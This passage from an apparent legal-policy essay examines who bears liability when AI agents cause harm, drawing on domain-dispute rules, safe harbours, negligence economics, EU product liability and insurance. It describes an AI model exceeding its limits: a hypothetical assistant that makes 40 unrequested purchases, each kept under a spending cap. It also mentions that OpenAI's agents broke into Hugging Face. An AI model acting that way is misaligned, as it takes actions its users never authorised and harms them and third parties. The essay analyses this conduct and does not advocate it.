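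A trademark owner must prove three things: the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, the holder has no legitimate interest in the domain name, and the holder registered and used it in bad faith. The owner pays a fee, which starts at $1,500 at WIPO. The registrar locks the name, the holder has 20 days to respond, and one or three panellists decide from written evidence, usually within about two months of the complaint. They can cancel the name or transfer it to the trademark owner, but can't award money.

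WIPO received a record 6,282 domain-name cases in 2025, up from 6,168 in 2024 and 6,192 in 2023 (Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026)). These figures include cases under similar policies for country domains. WIPO has resolved more than 80,000 cases in 25 years, far fewer than the number of copyright notices sent to Google, partly because each domain complaint costs money and needs a human decision.

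Four features explain most of the policy's success. Panels decide only a narrow question, so they can decline a dispute between former business partners over who owns a company. Every case has a respondent to notify, because the registrar has an account for whoever controls the name. The panel can decide without a reply, so a false name on the account doesn't stop the case. The registrar only has to change its records to carry out the remedy, so nobody has to find the speculator's bank account.

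Finally, the loser can go to court. The registrar waits ten business days before carrying out a decision, and keeps waiting if the holder sues in time. A WIPO panel awarded barcelona.com to the city's council in 2000, but in 2003 an American appeals court let the company that had registered the name keep it. In England, by contrast, a court held in 2015 that the policy gave a losing holder no separate right to have a judge decide the case again.

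Trademark owners choose which organisation hears their complaint, which could lead these organisations to favour them. Michael Geist's *Fair.com?* (2001) found that complainants won 82% of cases at WIPO and 83% at its main competitor, but only 63% at a smaller provider, which soon closed. The smaller provider may have received weaker cases, but providers still have an incentive to favour complainants. Deliberate abuse by complainants seems rare. *2025 Q2 Domain Dispute Digest* (Isenberg, 2025) reports that panels found bad-faith complaints in 1.3% of decisions in one quarter. The true rate may be higher, because many domain holders never respond to complaints and so don't point out the abuse.

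ICANN has kept the policy's three-part test unchanged since 1999. The policy succeeds by the standard used for the internet bodies, but only for trademark owners who want a domain name. It provides no remedy for someone who lost money on a fake banking site.

Agent registries could copy it for disputes over names. If a stranger listed a tool server under company D's name, an arbitrator could order C to remove the listing or transfer it to D. C would have to suspend a dangerous listing before the arbitrator decides, since the harmful Postmark server was public for only days. But the arbitrator couldn't decide who owes the consulting firm $100,000, because that dispute isn't narrow and C can't carry out the remedy.

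### What the four models assume

Each model works best for an intermediary that did not create the harmful item, can identify the user who did, and can remove it.

| Model | Did not create the item | Can identify the user | Can remove the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Required | Not required, but the victim may have nobody else to sue | Not required |
| US copyright safe harbour | Required | Needed to close repeat infringers' accounts | Required after notice |
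| EU exemption | Required, along with a neutral role | Required for sellers on marketplaces | Required after notice |
| Domain-name policy | The customer picks the name | The registrar has the customer's account | The registrar can cancel or transfer the name |

Company C fits this description fairly well because the developer wrote the tool server, and C could verify who the developer is and can delist the server. A cloud company that rents the developer a machine fits too. But if C ranked servers with its own algorithm, it might lose the European exemption for the reason the court gave in Coyote's case.

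A's assistant fits badly, because it chose to turn the office manager's request into 40 orders that she never saw. A could reply that it only carried out her instructions, as a search engine does. That argument would be stronger if the assistant had passed her message to D unchanged and let D interpret it.

A court in Munich has already rejected a similar defence. Google's AI-written search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, although the cited sources made no such connection. Techdirt reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction. This is an early ruling from one regional court, so it doesn't settle the matter for Europe, and it concerned statements rather than purchases. In the United States, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't protect what generative AI produces. Judges don't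 have to follow their view, but the law's wording supports it, since it protects companies only for information that someone else provided.

Identifying the user doesn't help much either when the user didn't choose the harmful act. A knows who the office manager is, but closing her account, as a host closes a repeat infringer's, would not stop the assistant from making the same mistake for another customer. A Ninth Circuit ruling in August raised a related problem under American hacking law. According to Techdirt, the judges held that a person, not the AI agent, gains access to a computer. Masnick says the hard part is working out which person. It could be the customer who gave the instruction or the company that built and ran the agent.

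Removal fails because an agent's action has usually taken effect by the time anyone complains. A host can still limit the damage from a defamatory post by taking it down a week later. But the assistant sent its 40 orders within minutes, and deleting the messages afterwards would not cancel the tickets. A could stop the assistant from buying more, but only D can reverse the sale.

The older rules could therefore still protect registries and hosts such as C, provided they act on notices promptly. But A has little reason to expect the same protection for purchases that its own software chose. A claim against A would more naturally rest on contract, product liability or agency law.

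## Dividing liability along a chain of AI agents

The consulting firm would probably have to pay for the 40 tickets first and then look for someone to reimburse it. The table applies the main candidate rules to the firm's loss. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took proper care.

| Rule | Who pays | What the firm must prove | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and agency law | The firm pays D, then claims from A | A broke its contract | The office manager's instruction, A's terms and the orders its assistant sent |
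| Negligence | Whoever was careless | A duty of care, carelessness, and that it caused the loss | What each service received and passed on, and what its owner knew of the risk |
| Product liability | The maker of the defective software or component | A defect that caused a kind of harm the law covers | The software and model versions in use that day |
| Strict liability for one designated company | That company, for example A | A's assistant made the purchases and they caused the loss | The instruction and the orders |
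| Compulsory insurance or a common fund | An insurer, or everyone who contributes | The loss falls within the policy or the fund's rules | The instruction, the orders and proof of payment |

### Why D can probably keep the money

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, so an AI agent doesn't qualify. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. A human assistant who bought tickets when the office manager had asked only for a hold might owe the firm compensation. Software can't owe anyone money, so the firm has to claim from A.

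D is in a stronger position. Forty-nine American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under it, two programs can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did, so D can argue that it received 40 valid orders. The act lets a person cancel a mistake made while dealing with someone else's program if the program gave them no chance to correct it. But the office manager never dealt with D's agent, and the mistake was in how A's assistant carried out her request.

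A Singapore case suggests how a court might look for a misunderstanding between two programs. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led trading programs to buy at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and in 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled against it, with one judge dissenting. The court asked what the seller's programmer had known, and found that he hadn't written the program to exploit other people's mistakes. On that reasoning, the firm would have to show that D's developers knew that assistants often send "reserve" when they mean a hold.

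Banks are writing similar rules into their contracts. Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's terms, which also cover business banking, have treated any instruction from a customer's AI agent as authorised by the customer, "without further verification" (Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses (ActuIA, 2026, *Agents IA*). The bank is also blocking outside agents from customer accounts (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*).

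The banks have a reasonable argument, because a bank that receives the right password can't tell whether the agent misunderstood its owner. But Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna* that several large American banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants, so they may also gain if customers avoid other companies' agents. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether such terms are unfair. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect lawsuits to test the limits of consumer protection law. As a business, the consulting firm would get little help from that law.

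The firm's remaining claim is under its contract with A. Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees. If the firm paid A $6,000 a year under such a contract, it could recover at most 6% of its loss. It would also have to show that the assistant's purchases breached the contract. A would argue that every purchase was below the $3,000 limit, and the firm would reply that a limit is useless if the assistant can split one task into 40 purchases.

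### Companies held to what their software did

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims for the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

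Moffatt won his negligence claim. He had to show that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that he had reasonably relied on its answer. He had a screenshot to prove what the chatbot told him. If A's assistant had told the office manager that her seats were on hold, the firm could make much the same argument. But the case involved one company and one chatbot on its own website, so the tribunal didn't have to divide responsibility. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

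American judges have since let claims proceed against companies further back in a chain:

- Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants, for discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to it.
- Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her son, who had used its chatbots heavily, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let her pursue product liability claims over the app's design. She could also pursue Google, on the theory that it had supplied a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether they were liable.

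Both rulings came early, before the claimants had to prove anything. They help the firm only a little, because Mobley sued under discrimination law and Garcia sued over a death, whereas the firm has lost only money. But the ruling in Garcia's case suggests that B couldn't escape every claim merely because A sold the finished product.

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, filed in November 2025, concerns whether a customer's permission is enough for an agent to use a platform. Perplexity's Comet browser shopped on Amazon for its users, and Amazon alleged that Comet disguised itself as an ordinary visitor. Perplexity replied that Comet was acting for the user. Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* suggests that delegation should determine on whose behalf an agent acts, and the platform's permission where it may act. On that view, D could refuse entry to A's assistant but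 couldn't deny that the assistant was acting for the firm.

Some states have passed laws rejecting Air Canada's argument. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that someone else was at fault or that the harm was unforeseeable. In the travel example, A couldn't blame its assistant under this law, but could still blame the developer's new default. Utah adopted a narrower rule in 2024, which covers breaches of its consumer protection laws.

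### What a precaution is worth to the company that pays for it

A negligence claim depends on whether someone failed to take a reasonable precaution. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of the precaution with the harm it would prevent on average.

Suppose A's assistant has a 10% chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss like the one in the example. A could have the assistant add up all the purchases for a task and ask for confirmation before buying anything non-refundable. This check would cost $5,000 a year and cut the chance to 2%, so the average yearly loss would fall from $10,000 to $2,000. The $8,000 saved is $3,000 more than the check costs, so by Hand's test A would be careless not to add it.

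But A's own incentive depends on how much of the loss it would have to pay. If A bears 30%, the check saves it only $2,400, and A is better off without it. In general, a company gains from a precaution when

*s* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c*

where *s* is its share of the loss, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of harm before and after, *L* is the size of the loss and *c* is the cost of the precaution. Here A would add the check only if its share were above 5,000 / 8,000, or 62.5%.

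At most one company in a chain can bear more than 62.5% of a loss. If a court split the $100,000 equally among A, B, D and the developer, each would bear 25% and none would add the check, even if each could do so for $5,000. Dividing blame among many parties can leave nobody with a reason to prevent the next accident, even if the division seems fair.

The companies could share the cost of the check instead. When A bears 30% of the liability, adding the check would save the others $5,600, more than A's $2,600 shortfall. But they would have to know about one another and agree who pays, and companies in a delegation chain may never have had contact. A might also add the check to keep its customers, although most of them won't know it exists until something goes wrong.

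Negligence gives a slightly stronger incentive than dividing every loss, because a company that takes proper care pays nothing. If A is liable for 30% of a loss only when it was careless, the check saves it 30% of $10,000, or $3,000. That is still less than the check costs, but the share of liability at which the check becomes worthwhile for A falls to 50%. If A were the only careless company and had to pay for everything, the check would save it $10,000. The customer would then bear the $2,000 average loss that remains after the check. This assumes that the court knows which precautions were available and judges their cost correctly.

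The consulting firm might lose a claim against B or the developer even if it could prove exactly what they did wrong. It has no contract with either, and courts in the United States and England usually reject negligence claims between strangers when the loss is purely financial.

### The duty that MCP's maintainers and application developers leave to each other

In the April 2026 dispute over MCP's configuration file, Anthropic left the precaution to each application's developer. A developer can reply that it used the official software kit as supplied, and that a safer kit would have protected everyone. Each side can therefore regard the precaution as the other's duty.

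Comparing how much work each side would have to do doesn't easily settle who should be liable. The maintainers could repair the kit once, while thousands of developers would each have to write and test their own protection. But OX Security's fix would also have required work from every publisher, and the developers know better than the maintainers which users and programs can change the file on a particular product.

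Looking at who had control doesn't settle who is liable either. In a lawsuit, the protocol's maintainers would stress that developers are free to deviate from it, and the developers would stress that the maintainers have the power to define it.

The maintainers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list that states, for each known danger, which party must guard against it and what the other party may assume. A court wouldn't have to follow the list, but could treat it as evidence of what a careful developer should have done. Both groups should write the list, since maintainers working alone would have a reason to assign most of the duties to others.

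### Defective software under Europe's new rules

The European Union has largely answered this question for claims over defective products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) imposes strict liability for defects. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have to change their own laws to match, and Germany planned for its new act to take effect on the same day, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany*.

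The directive counts software as a product whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud. A company that sells an agent under its own name is a manufacturer even if someone else built it. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect.

None of this would help the consulting firm. Only people can claim under the directive, not companies. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses.

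Suppose instead that someone uses A's assistant at home, and a faulty tool server deletes her family photos. Liability under the directive would depend on each party's role:

- A is liable if it built the server into its product or authorised the connection. If she added the server herself, A isn't responsible for it merely because its product allowed the connection or recommended the brand.
- The developer is exempt if the server was free, open-source software supplied outside any business. A remains liable for the server if it integrated it into a commercial product.
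- If the developer supplied the server commercially, the customer can claim the full amount from either A or the developer. A small software company may agree with A beforehand that A won't pass the cost back to it, but that agreement can't reduce what the customer receives.
- B is liable if its model was defective and made the assistant defective, unless the defect came from A's design or instructions.

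The same logic would mostly favour MCP's maintainers in the configuration-file dispute. The directive normally excludes a nonprofit foundation that gives away a software kit, but covers a company that sells an application built on it. Anthropic would still be liable for its own commercial products that use the kit.

The directive also makes evidence easier to obtain. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption, but it can't contract out of its liability. LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025) predicts that the changes will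 lead to more claims.

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it sold the product, but not if the defect came from an update under its control. This exception suits tool servers. The old directive still covers assistants that were already on sale before the deadline, although a large enough modification may make one count as a new product. Courts will have to decide whether replacing the underlying model is large enough.

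### The liability proposal that the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive, which would have helped people bring negligence claims under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. Both individuals and companies could have relied on the directive, for any type of loss that national law already compensated. It might therefore have helped the consulting firm where the product directive can't, though only in countries that allow negligence claims for purely financial loss.

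The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament argued over it again this October. Socialist and Green members want a new liability law, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover the testing and development of AI too. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has taken the same view, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

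The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The AI Act lets regulators demand information and impose fines, but a fine doesn't compensate anyone who was harmed. Kokalari argues more convincingly that parts of the act aren't yet in force, so it is too early to know how much harm they will prevent. Last summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI has since suggested liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such attacks can harm people who aren't customers of anyone involved, so victims can't count on a contract to protect them.

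### When a company in the chain can't pay

Suppose a court found the developer 40% responsible for the tickets, A 35% and D 25%. Suppose also that the developer was insolvent. Under proportionate liability, each company pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the firm can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company then has to recover the others' shares. The table assumes that the firm collects from A.

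| Rule | Developer pays | A pays | D pays | The firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | $0 | $35,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several, with A absorbing the missing share | $0 | $75,000 | $25,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, with the missing share divided between A and D | $0 | $58,333 | $41,667 | $0 |

Proportionate liability makes the customer bear the risk that a company she has never heard of goes bankrupt. Joint and several liability moves that risk to A, which at least chose to connect to the server. It also changes A's incentives. A wouldn't add the $5,000 check if it expected to pay 35% of the loss, or even 58.3%, which is just below the share that would make the check worthwhile. It would add the check if it expected to pay 75%.

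A can fairly object that it would be paying for someone else's mistake. Claimants would also have a reason to sue the richest company in the chain, even if its part was minor. Many American states have limited joint and several liability for these reasons. In Texas, for example, a defendant can normally owe the full amount only if it is more than 50% responsible, so none of the three companies would owe it. The EU directive keeps joint and several liability for the harms it covers.

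A compromise would make A fully liable only for services it chose. If the customer had connected the server herself, A would owe only its own share. Being liable for its choices would give A a reason to check whether a developer is insured or can pay, although it might also drop hobbyists who can't.

### Harm that no defective part explains

A court might find that nobody in the travel example was careless and that no product was defective. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, covers failures of this kind, which can arise between agents and lie beyond any single organisation's controls. It distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations have agreed on rules, and open environments with no central authority. The travel bookings belong in the third group,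 where controls depend most on public infrastructure and collective action.

One response is to widen the definition of a defect. The EU directive already requires courts to consider how a product will foreseeably be affected by other products that people use with it. An assistant that works well alone might be defective if it predictably misunderstands common booking services. This places the duty on companies that can test their products with other products, but it can't cover combinations that nobody could reasonably have predicted. Chaffer favours judging agents by an objective standard of conduct and holding the people who design, deploy or rely on them to that standard. Courts then don't have to ask what a program intended, but a claimant still has to show that someone fell below the standard.

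Making one designated company strictly liable avoids the question of fault. International nuclear treaties, for example, make the operator of a power station liable for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. Everyone knows in advance whom to sue and who needs insurance. In the travel example, A is the best candidate, because it sells the assistant to the customer, sees her instructions, chose the tool server and can add the check. If A bore the whole loss, spending $5,000 on the check would save it $8,000 on average.

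D might sometimes be a better choice to bear liability, since it could ask for confirmation of unusual orders or allow a short period for free cancellation, perhaps at very little cost. But D serves agents from many companies and can't see what their customers asked for. A legislator could give A the main liability and still require D to offer confirmation on large non-refundable sales.

Customers also need a reason to be careful. If A had to pay for every disappointing purchase, the office manager could approve tickets without reading the terms and later say she had wanted a hold. The law could reduce a customer's compensation when she was at fault, as the EU directive allows, or make her bear the first 10% of each loss.

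### Small companies and open-source contributors

Strict liability may favour large firms. A $100,000 claim is 10% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $1 million, but 0.001% for one that takes in $10 billion. A large firm can also employ lawyers and negotiate cheaper insurance. Someone who publishes a free tool server earns nothing from it and may stop publishing it if a bug could cost them their savings.

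This is a strong objection to making every publisher strictly liable, but a weaker one to making A liable. The EU exempts non-commercial open-source software and makes the business that builds it into a product responsible. The contributor can keep publishing, and the customer still has a company to sue. The exemption needs limits, because otherwise a company could move its riskiest code into a nonprofit project and still profit from it.

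Liability would still burden small companies that sell assistants. If only a few large companies could afford it, customers would have less choice and more agents would run on the same products. A liability cap based on revenue would protect small sellers but leave their customers with uncompensated losses. Insurance avoids some of that trade-off because a small company can buy cover for a loss it couldn't pay itself.

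### Compulsory insurance and a common fund

British law on automated vehicles suggests how compulsory insurance could work. Under a 2018 act, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then claim from whoever was responsible. For agents, A's insurer would pay the consulting firm promptly and could then try to recover the money from the developer and D. Insurers have lawyers and can obtain technical records more easily than an office manager.

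Insurance can also reward precautions, but the insurer would need to verify that the check worked and kept working after updates. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a policy covering all of A's $100,000 loss would cost $10,000 a year without the check and $2,000 with it, so the discount would more than pay for the check. If the law made A liable for only 30% of the loss, the discount would be $2,400, too little to pay for the check. Compulsory insurance makes sure that money is available, but it doesn't correct a poor division of liability.

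Insurers may also be reluctant to sell the cover, because many agents run on the same models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 10% chance of a $100,000 claim. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, or $10 million, and will very rarely see more than 130. If one faulty update to B's model affects all the companies, the insurer faces 1,000 claims, or $100 million. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Some specialist insurers sell cover for AI mistakes, but a law that made cover compulsory before enough was available would force small companies out of the market.

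A common fund can pay when there is no insurer or solvent company to sue. Britain's motor insurers finance a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. The EU directive lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, when nobody liable can pay, but only for harms it covers. A fund for agents could collect a levy on their purchases. At 0.1%, the levy on the consulting firm's $100,000 of tickets would have been $100, and the fund would need to collect it on $100 million of purchases to cover one $100,000 loss.

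A fund also has the weakest effect on behaviour, because a careful seller and a careless one pay the same levy. If the fund compensated every customer automatically, A would have no reason to spend $5,000 on the check. The fund should therefore pay only when the customer can't recover from A or its insurer, and should take over her claim so that it can pursue anyone who later turns out to be responsible.
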